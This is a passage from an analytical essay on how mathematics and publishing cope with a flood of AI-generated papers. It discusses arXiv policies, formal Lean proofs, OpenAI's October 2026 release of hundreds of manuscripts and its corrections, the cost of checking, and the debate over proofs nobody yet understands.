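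Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets the amount of volunteer time determine how much science enters the record each month. She also points out that rejected submissions count towards it. Counting them gives authors a reason to choose carefully, though it seems harsh. An author with ten drafts usually has some idea which two are best, while a moderator would have to read all ten to find out. If rejections did not count, the author could send all ten and see which got through, which would favour the papers whose faults moderators are worst at spotting. The cap partly replaces the effort of writing, which used to limit how much authors submitted.

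arXiv had already introduced a penalty for carelessness. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year ban if their papers contain unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) quotes the standard of proof, "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", and gives examples such as citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Such mistakes are cheap to confirm and show that the author did not read the paper properly. Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). It is also easy to avoid by checking the references, which makes a paper tidier without making its argument any better.

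### Disclosure of AI use

arXiv requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, and holds them responsible for everything in a paper however they produced it. Disclosure would help with triage if the papers that report AI use were less reliable than the rest, but the authors who disclose are probably more careful than those who hide it. If readers treat disclosure as a warning, they also give everyone a reason to stop disclosing.

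Most disclosures of AI use include too little information to be useful. Avasthi explains that she had Claude turn her complaints into a draft and then argued with it. The mathematician Michael Goldman, in an essay on journals, says he used AI to brainstorm and explore the literature. Readers learn how the text was produced but not whether anyone checked the claims. They could decide much more easily which claims to examine first if authors stated which ones they had and had not verified themselves.

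Even that would depend on authors understanding their own papers. Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns in *A new type of paper mill* that a business could have AI systems find worthwhile problems and solve a few, then sell authorship of the results. Checking for errors would not expose these papers because they would be correct, and AI-text detectors would fail because the buyer could rewrite the text. Journals currently have no step for confirming that submitters know what is in their papers. One reader proposed that authors also post a video, but Dolores-Cuenca had already noted that people give bad talks for many reasons, including stage fright and language barriers.

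Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October, and the resulting *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) recommends that a paper's authors should together understand it in detail and answer for its claims, unless the paper specifies who did what. The report says that neither formal proofs nor AI checks replace this understanding and accountability.

### Reputation

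Most readers begin with the names on the paper. Aaronson admits that a claimed breakthrough from Alexander Razborov, a leading complexity theorist, would get his attention in a way that a stranger's would not, although he left names out of his list because of the danger of elitism. Reputation is informative because someone who has been right many times is more likely to be right again and has more to lose from a false claim. It also takes almost no effort to use, which is one reason arXiv relies on it. New submitters usually need an endorsement from an established author, and since January 2026 an institutional email address alone no longer exempts them.

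Relying on reputation can lead mathematicians to trust flawed proofs or dismiss sound ones. Mel Hochster's standing made a proof of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture more credible, but the proof turned out to have a gap. Voevodsky thought errors like his own survived because people trusted the authors. Heegner lacked such standing, and his essentially correct proof was dismissed. Reputation is also becoming harder to judge, because a good publication record is weaker evidence when the person may have bought the papers or had a model write them.

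In *The Weimar of knowledge*, Gilestro (2026) argues that as papers lose their value, readers will rely more on reputation and turn to whatever comes from well-known institutions. Anthropic and OpenAI can already skip journals because people will read their work regardless. He compares reputation to land, which owners inherit and collect rent on without producing anything new. He also notes that judging papers by a fixed procedure is recent. *Nature* did not require outside refereeing until 1973, and it published Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA without refereeing because the head of their laboratory vouched for it.

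People still earn reputations by being right, so the comparison with land is too strong. But they can do this only if somebody reads their first papers.

### Formal proofs and public checking

A journal could avoid judging authors by requiring a formal proof with every submission. In 2008 Aaronson compared this idea to telling an injured patient in an emergency room that everyone should wear seat belts. One of his readers asked whether it was possible to formalise the proof of a serious modern theorem. AI models have since made formalisation far less work, and the rule would leave that work to the person making the claim. Fukui found the gap in his own magic-square proof by formalising it, and the reviewer only had to suggest doing so.

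Even with a formal proof, people still have to read the formal statement and decide whether the theorem matters. A system like LeanConjecturer could fill a journal with correct but uninteresting results. Strictly requiring formal proofs would also exclude good work in fields where Lean lacks the basic definitions, and authors who can't afford the computing. The Harvard report recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, which seems right for now.

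With public comment, readers choose what to check. Every problem on Bloom's Erdős site has a discussion thread where visitors can post a solution, point out an error or mention a forgotten paper. When an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, Bloom quickly explained that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that he had not known about. The site benefits from a narrow subject and a maintainer who knows it well, but much of the work falls on him and a fairly small group of regular contributors.

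*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a more general site for AI-generated proofs. Anyone can post a proof, and others can report gaps, suggest repairs, say that the result is already known or certify that the proof seems correct. These reviewers get visible credit, which journal referees rarely do. The site also records failures so that groups don't repeat the same search. Trombetti started it with AI papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list in group theory, and says he hasn't checked every detail.

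Readers need this kind of disclosure, but it is also what Hahnel calls a request for work, and Trombetti gives no figures for how many people have answered it. Credit may attract some checkers, but they will probably prefer famous problems and short proofs, leaving long proofs of obscure theorems unchecked. A few favourable comments are also weak evidence, as the three readers who liked the graph isomorphism paper showed.

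### Shorter papers and fewer journals

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes that journals and conferences stop reviewing prose. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length containing the methods, data and code. AI models would rerun the code, recalculate the statistics and produce a checklist. Human reviewers would read the brief and the checklist, and judge whether the aim is worthwhile, the approach convincing and the likely gain worth the effort. A paper would have to pass both the AI checks and the human review.

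At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs six minutes to read the brief and 40 to read a 20-page paper of 10,000 words, so reading briefs would let them get through almost seven times as many submissions. Reviewers could then keep up with about three more doublings of arXiv's volume. Kostakos suggests they would also be less tempted to hand the job to a model if it took less time.

Reviewers might reward a good sales pitch. Kostakos answers that a brief whose claims don't trace back to a sound appendix would fail the machine check, and that rerunning an analysis is a better test than a tired reviewer skimming the methods. That is true of analyses a computer can repeat, but less so of a laboratory experiment or a choice of comparison group that makes a result look better than it is. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for written research ideas were mostly poor guides to how the finished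 projects turned out. This is some evidence against judging work by its pitch, though the comparison is imperfect because those reviewers had no results or checklist to look at. Kostakos presents no data and leaves open who would audit the verifying models. A conference could learn a lot by reviewing the same papers both ways.

In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, Goldman (2026) would rather do without journals. They are slow. In 2025, the median time from submission to acceptance at four mathematics journals was between 12 and 17 months. He trusts an AI audit of a proof more than a human one, including his own. He says that mathematicians choosing what to read already hear about new papers from arXiv, colleagues and seminars, long before a journal accepts them. That leaves the use of journal names in hiring and promotion, which he thinks committees should give up.

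The Harvard report recommends that departments place less value on being the first to prove a result, especially when AI can obtain the argument with little work, and more on exposition, new questions and the upkeep of shared resources. If committees followed this advice, authors would have less reason to submit weak papers, which no screening rule can achieve. Committees change slowly, though, and judging an exposition takes longer than counting publications.

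### What happens to outsiders

Goldman's description of how mathematicians find papers fits someone with colleagues and a seminar. A researcher without either depends more on journals, where an editor has to make some decision about every submission. Gilestro fears that careful work from little-known laboratories will fail at the first pass because nobody has time to look at it. Hahnel opposes any system that lets people contribute only if they belong to the right institution. Reputation filters and submission caps can both look like ways of keeping out researchers who lack these connections.

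Removing the limits would not get outsiders' papers read. Suppose readers can examine 1,000 papers a month and choose them at random. An outsider's paper has a 20% chance of being read if 5,000 arrive, but only a 2% chance if 50,000 do. In practice, readers rely more on familiar names as the number of papers grows. Gilestro himself argues that free access is worth little when attention is scarce.

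A cap of two papers a month doesn't hurt an unknown researcher with one good proof, and it gives moderators more time for that proof by holding back people who would send twenty. The rule about rejected submissions is harder on newcomers, since moderators probably reject their papers more often. Choosing papers by reputation puts newcomers at a direct disadvantage, especially when the queue is long.

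Outsiders do best when others can check their claims without trusting them. Anyone could have confirmed the Jacobian counterexample, no matter who posted it. A formal proof gives a longer argument some of the same advantage. Heegner's readers rejected his paper because it quoted a false statement, but a Lean version would have shown that his proof did not depend on that statement.

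## The OpenAI release of 372 results in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. The manuscripts form 372 groups, each reporting a result on an open problem or a few related ones. OpenAI has no trouble getting mathematicians to look at its work, but this was far more than they could read.

OpenAI's newest internal model produced the results. In its 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company said that it had begun training the model on 28 August and that the model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

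### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

The shares in this table come from Leech and colleagues, who went through the release in its first four days. The approximate counts are calculated from those shares.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a released result | 372 | 9% of those attempted |
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
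| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
| Results with the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning | 10 | 3% |

Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Some counterexamples are as quick to check as Alpöge's map, but others need a long proof that they have the right properties. The remaining results are mostly general proofs, which someone has to read or formalise.

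OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI listed two exceptions to its standard procedure: the paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which a person edited for readability, and the paper on a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

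OpenAI did not release the model, the prompts for the other 362 results or the model's full reasoning. In the repository's description, it warned that "some of the unformalized results," those without Lean proofs, "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Fortnow's page lists 103 of the groups, mostly in computer science and combinatorics, and marks the ones that have Lean proofs, so a specialist can see which papers most need a human check.

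### The 4,000 attempts

The *denominator* is the number of problems attempted, including the failures. Without it, it is hard to judge how good a system is from a list of successes. OpenAI gave no denominator when it released ten results in August. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. The rumour is weak evidence, but nobody outside the company could correct it.

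In October, OpenAI reported results on 372 of 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or 6% for full solutions only. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Both figures could be accurate if they refer to different lists, because a success rate depends on who chose the problems and how. For example, if the earlier list was 100 of the 4,000 problems, the model could have solved 45 of those and 327 of the other 3,900, or 8%.

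Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro on each result, not three. That would raise Leech and colleagues' range to roughly $1,100–$11,000 a result. OpenAI priced the ten August results at $2,000 in total. With 490 failures at the same price per problem, the total would have been $100,000.

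OpenAI released only the results it believed the model had solved, so the 9% rate isn't the chance that a released paper is right. But the failures still matter, because each one gave the company's own checks a chance to accept a wrong solution. Suppose the model solved 335 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong solution to each of the other 3,665. A check that accepted 1% of the wrong solutions would have let through about 37, bringing the total released to 372. Nearly all of the 37 would be among the roughly 216 results without Lean proofs, so about one in six of those results would be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because the model may often have admitted that it had failed.

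OpenAI gave the total but seems not to have named the problems that the model could not solve. In Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the computer scientist writes that he was surprised not to find his own conjecture about quantum computing in the release. "Surely they tried it," he adds, but he was guessing. From a list of failures, he could have learned whether they had, and others could have gotten some idea of which problems are hard for AI. A month later, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved his conjecture using an internal version of Claude.

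### One sign error and three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers used. One of the three concerned a test case for the Hodge conjecture in eight-dimensional spaces.

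A wrong sign can do this much damage when a construction needs two terms to cancel. For example, the construction may rely on 3 and −3 adding up to zero. If the second term should have been +3, the total is 6, and careful work in the later steps can't fix the error.

Papers that rely on each other are more likely to fail together. Suppose three papers each have a 5% chance of containing a fatal mistake of their own. The chance that all three fail is about 1 in 8,000 if they are unrelated, but about 1 in 19 if two of them rely on the third. The expected number of failures also rises, from 0.15 to about 0.25, because each dependent paper can fail through its own mistake or through one in the paper it relies on.

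In this example, finding and repairing any mistake in the shared paper cuts the expected number of failures by about 0.15, compared with only 0.05 for the argument in one of the dependent papers. This suggests that readers with limited time should start with the results that other papers use, even if those results are less famous.

The release contains longer chains of dependent results. One of its best-known papers answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The paper is 62 pages long and relies on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. With the same 5% chance of a mistake in each, the probability that all three are sound is 86%. A specialist who carefully checked the 62 pages and found no mistakes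 would still not have checked the other two results.

Formal proofs can stop this if they cover the whole chain. Four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and its Lean proof covers whatever they take from it. But if a Lean proof takes an unchecked result from the same release as an axiom, the new theorem still depends on that result being correct.

### Corrections and confirmations

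By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues say this is normal for new research, and human authors do often fix their preprints. OpenAI keeps every earlier version public, so readers can see what changed.

These 17 known problems do not give an error rate for the release, because the number found depends on how many papers people had read closely by then, which nobody has counted. A paper with no recorded correction may be sound, or it may have had no readers. Paying specialists to check 50 randomly chosen unformalised papers would give a better estimate. If they found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors among the unformalised papers would probably be below 6%.

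Outsiders have since examined several famous results. The best-documented case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations, where each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns. It states that even when some choice of values would satisfy 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. OpenAI supplied a paper and a Lean proof.

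Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, started reading that evening. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble the main claims from passages scattered across the paper. She then spent nearly all her working time on it for several weeks, with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues.

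In early November, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture explaining the new error-correcting code central to the proof and why it avoids the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts. There was not enough time to cover the soundness analysis, which shows that an unsolvable problem never turns into equations that someone could satisfy by accident. By then, other experts were writing clearer versions of the proof.

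Other results gained support in different ways:

- Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November. This implies OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem, which therefore has a second proof by another route.
- The release contained a modest lower bound related to Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. On 23 November Anthropic proved the conjecture itself, and OpenAI added its own proof to the repository later the same day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes, the two companies obtained slightly different bounds.

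The theorems in this list are as secure as any in the release, but specialists chose them because they were important. Readers can infer little from their success about a paper that has no Lean proof and addresses a minor problem no one is waiting to see solved.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI asked for advice before it published the results. It approached several mathematicians about an external board, and they and the company agreed to create an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

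The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them, which may be less than half. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-assisted result publish it in the ordinary way. The table covers results that nobody understands yet.

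| The group asked AI companies to | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and said it was working to release the model |
| Search the literature and cite the source of each idea | Published papers with unreliable citations and promised to improve them in future releases |
| Have a model rewrite each proof as a readable paper | Published papers of very uneven quality |
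| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model and give the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time and the cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% and promised more |
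| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the total number of attempts |
| Fund human understanding through independent non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

A recent case prompted the recommendation on citations. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the company had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. A missing citation is unfair to the earlier author and slows checking, because a referee who knows where an idea came from can start with what is new.

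OpenAI did best on formal proofs and on the total number of attempts, both of which it had neglected or could have avoided. It did worst on readability. The group had pointed out that companies could easily improve the papers with their own models, and Moshkovitz's use of GPT-6 Astra suggests this was possible. OpenAI's failure to publish its prompts is harder to excuse, since sharing a file takes almost no work.

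Some of the group's requests conflicted. It wanted companies to release important results "as soon as possible", but also to rewrite the papers, search the literature and formalise the proofs first. OpenAI published a week after the recommendations appeared. If it had waited another month, the papers would probably have been better, but specialists would have spent that month working on problems that OpenAI knew its model had solved.

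### What it would cost to read everything

Grading each solution in First Proof's second round took about a day and a half of expert time, and those experts already knew one correct answer. The October papers are often long, and nobody outside OpenAI had an answer to compare them with. Forty hours is therefore a reasonable middle assumption for the time a specialist needs to check one manuscript properly. The table also shows a much lower and a much higher figure, and it uses 1,800 working hours a year and an assumed cost of $75 an hour.

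| Time per manuscript | Total for 722 manuscripts | Working years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 7,220 hours | 4 | $0.5 million |
| 40 hours | 28,880 hours | 16 | $2.2 million |
| 160 hours | 115,520 hours | 64 | $8.7 million |

Producing the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or $37,000–$372,000 at Leech and colleagues' prices. Reading the manuscripts, at 40 hours each, would cost between 6 and 60 times as much. If the failed attempts cost the same per problem, the whole search came to between $400,000 and $4 million, and the reading would cost between half as much and five times as much as the search. Most claims about how cheap AI mathematics has become leave out the failures, so they overstate the gap in cost between finding results and checking them.

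The gap in time is large on any of these assumptions. The model produced everything within six weeks of the start of its training, while reading it all would take 16 years of work from people with rare skills, whom institutions can't simply hire more of. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton names three results he cares about and says there are at least ten more. With about two manuscripts for each result, those 13 would take him about 1,000 hours, or nearly seven months of full-time work. He himself estimated "months" after a quick look at the papers.

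Lean proofs reduce the total time needed by readers who only want to know which theorems are true. If these readers only have to look at the formal statements for 42% of the manuscripts, the middle estimate falls from 16 working years to a little over nine. The estimate stays at 16 years for readers like Wilton, who want to know why the theorems are true.

### The arguments over the release

Aaronson defends publication mainly by arguing that mathematical problems belong to everyone, so anyone may solve them, including a company that many mathematicians dislike. He thinks objections to AI solving open problems need to show harm to the public, and that the objections he has seen mostly concern mathematicians' own careers. He also expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do a lot with them, some of it practical. The number theorist Tim Santens had considered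 the quasi-Riemann theorem "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that a favourite technique of his had helped to solve two seemingly unrelated problems.

Aaronson's last argument is that nobody could enforce a ban, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same abilities. Events in November partly support him. Within weeks, Anthropic matched or exceeded several of OpenAI's results, and a startup proved Aaronson's own conjecture. But these results, like OpenAI's, came from models that were not on general sale, so for a short time at least, an agreement between two companies would have covered most of the work.

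The main organised opposition came from the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), a collective that mathematicians had launched in September. Its members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-written text. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the association called the release "a demonstration of power", rejected the claim that it advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. People on social media especially mocked the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compared it to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his identities.

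The joke misses part of the complaint, because Ramanujan's letter to Hardy did not use up most of the known problems in several fields in one day. Wilton argues that open problems are a shared resource that mathematicians built up over decades and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Henry Bradford worries that talented young people will no longer spend years learning the subject. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields medallists had expressed similar alarm in September. These harms would extend beyond mathematicians to the public if society later needs people who can judge what AI systems prove.

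OpenAI's repository gives the number of attempts, so Wilton's further accusation that the company hides its failure rate is unfair. His complaint that it named no authors and submitted nothing to journals is stronger. A paper without an author has nobody to answer a referee's questions, so each reader has to work out the unclear steps alone.

The advisory group asked companies not to test such problems on private models at all, but to publish important results quickly once they had them. OpenAI followed only the recommendation to publish quickly. Both sides quote the group selectively. Aaronson describes the release as following the group's recommendation, while the Association for Human Mathematics emphasises the request not to test.

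Once the results existed, keeping them secret would have been worse than publishing them, because specialists would have kept working on problems that OpenAI knew its model had solved. Critics have a stronger case against the condition of the papers, which OpenAI published without rewriting them first. This saved the company some computing time but left hundreds of specialists to do that work separately.

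## Results that are correct but not yet understood

Clearer papers would have saved specialists time, but mathematicians can't make much use of even a correct, readable proof until they work out why it works and how it fits with what they already know.

### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the July 2026 congress, Tao divides solving a problem into three stages that people tend to conflate. *Generation* produces a proof, and *verification* confirms that it is correct. *Digestion*, which should give a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof", covers everything that lets other people explain and reuse the result, from a clear write-up and refereeing to inclusion in textbooks.

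Tao arrives at these stages by trying to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. If they want as many solutions as possible, they will get a lot of wrong ones, like the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that already arrive by email. Requiring verification removes those, but a long, correct proof that nobody understands would still qualify. Even a readable proof can go unused, so he adds that other mathematicians should accept the result and build it into the standard theory. AI has sped up generation and verification much more than digestion, which authors can't complete without other people.

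His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. "Incomplete" is a judgement about what the proof contributes, since the theorem is true either way.

### The first reading of the Unique Games proof

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had already been verified and came with a Lean certificate when Dana Moshkovitz opened it on 6 October. She had never doubted the conjecture, and few people were better prepared to read the paper. But in messages Aaronson published the next day, she compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics.

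Bad writing was only part of the trouble. Proofs in this area usually encode a value as a long string of bits and test the string by checking a few of those bits. In the *long code*, a standard choice, the string lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A value with ten possibilities has 2¹⁰ such questions, so its string has 1,024 bits. A *noise test* picks two questions whose correct answers differ for only a few of the possible values, then compares the string's bits for those questions. The two bits nearly always match if the string encodes a single value, but differ more often if it blends many values.

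Moshkovitz knew the long code and a more compact alternative, the short code, but the paper used neither. The model had invented a new, recursively constructed code, which she called "alien craziness". The paper also relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not block its approach. She still thought there might be another proof based on a more natural code. None of this affects whether the theorem is true, but a specialist has to work it out before adapting the construction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines understanding similarly, as knowing why a proof works, which idea in it is essential and new, and how it connects to other results.

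### DeMillo and Lipton's argument

Some critics think that a text like the Unique Games paper isn't yet a proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) defend that position in *The Industrialization of Noise* with an argument they first made in 1979, with Alan Perlis, against a plan to prove computer programs correct. The three computer scientists argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read it, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. They said a proof that a program is correct could never earn the same trust, because it is so long and dull that nobody would do any of this.

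The new paper applies the argument to OpenAI's October release:

1. A theorem becomes knowledge through a social process, in which people read it, criticise it and absorb it into their own work.
2. That process runs on human attention, which is scarce.
3. AI has made proofs almost free to produce, so a mass release exhausts the attention available, and the good results get lost among the rest.

DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof and that mathematicians have no duty to read it. They say a computer check conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified".

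DeMillo and Lipton don't fully trust the checking either. They report that in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that the independent checker nanoda also missed the errors. Running two kernels therefore gives less protection than it seems to when both miss the same errors. But they also say that a blind proof, one that nobody can read, would be useless even if the checking were perfect. That claim depends on the three premises.

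### Proofs that mathematicians accepted without grasping them whole

The four colour theorem is a good test of the first premise. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. They still learned something useful from it, and Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of countries became part of the proof that finally worked.

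Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found that proof in 1976. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could remove that country, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries that a smallest counterexample can't contain, for similar but far more complicated reasons. They also showed that it would have to contain at least one of them, so no counterexample exists.

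In the proof of the four color theorem, a computer ruled out the arrangements one by one. Fukui notes that nobody could have done this by hand. Some mathematicians disliked the method, but textbooks now state the theorem as a fact. Later work shortened the list to 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. People absorbed the plan of the argument but left the cases to the machine, so nobody has absorbed the case check in the way the first premise requires.

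DeMillo and Lipton nearly concede this when they say they do not want to outlaw "tedious, machine-assisted case analysis". The remaining dispute is about how much of a proof can stay opaque, and which part. The Unique Games proof is a harder case than the four colour theorem because its first readers could not follow the central idea.

Human proofs can also be too large for any one person to grasp. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Its leaders announced that it was finished in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with more than 1,200 further pages. Other mathematicians used the theorem in the meantime. The first premise is more plausible if it requires only that enough people each understand a part and have reason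 to trust the others.

Attention is scarce, but certificates of correctness can reduce how much of it each sound proof takes. Suppose a specialist needs 400 hours to understand a long proof, and only one in five unverified proofs of this kind is right. Reading them all to the end takes an average of 2,000 hours for each sound proof, compared with 400 if every proof has a certificate. The real saving is smaller because many errors show up early, but DeMillo and Lipton's single bit is still very useful to a person deciding what to read.

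The third premise is the weakest as they state it. If mathematicians have no duty to read the October papers, the release takes up only the attention they choose to give it. A mass release can do more harm by changing what people get credit for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia and founded a machine-learning company. He hoped somebody would develop it, but later realised that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, confirms that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when they understand it better than its discoverer did.

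An AI company that posts hundreds of solutions has the same effect on hundreds of problems that Bessis had on one. The Unique Games Conjecture was famous enough to attract a team of experts anyway, but a minor result in the same release is not, and it may be years before anyone understands it.

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. This is close to Tao's rule about talks. Moshkovitz's public lecture in November went a long way towards meeting that standard for the Unique Games proof, although she had no part in producing it. Unreadable machine output can therefore become mathematics in DeMillo and Lipton's sense, but this takes a lot of expert time. Fukui concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would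 end up. Mathematicians now often ask for a Lean proof as part of that process.

### Theorems as a proxy for ideas

Bessis takes his motto from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis's second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove, and he knew it was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions was later the key to solving a well-known conjecture, and that solution made his reputation. He describes the self who solved the conjecture as a "social parasite" on the self who wrote the definitions.

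Rewarding people for proving theorems worked fairly well while solving a famous problem required a new idea, because the solution showed that someone had found one. An AI proof doesn't show this if nobody can extract an idea from it.

The 25 Fields medallists made a similar argument in the declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new methods, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also object to companies rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. More than 7,200 people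 had signed the declaration within five days.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and that the declaration treats the second attitude as the correct one.

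M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but finds the declaration evasive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. This criticism is fair, because the declaration says the profession will have to adapt in several ways but doesn't propose any change to how mathematicians get jobs or credit. Competition for priority makes people hurry too. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

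### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He argues that verified truths are useful whether or not anyone understands them. Mathematicians already build on theorems they have never fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and he sees machine-generated proofs as another case of this.

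Testing whether a number is prime shows how this can work. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test that is certain to be correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A later form of the test repeats a short calculation for every starting value up to 2(ln n)², where n is the number being tested and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 repetitions. Anthropic's proof of the hypothesis in November removed that condition, and a programmer can rely on the test without reading the proof. The practical gain is small because other methods already gave certainty, but many theorems in number theory depend on the same hypothesis.

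The statement of the Unique Games theorem is also useful on its own. It applies, for example, to the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, so algorithm designers know not to spend years looking for a fast method with a better guarantee.

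DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, since a theorem that assumes a conjecture stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true. They are right about the mathematics, but that validity doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular number is prime.

### AI as an explainer

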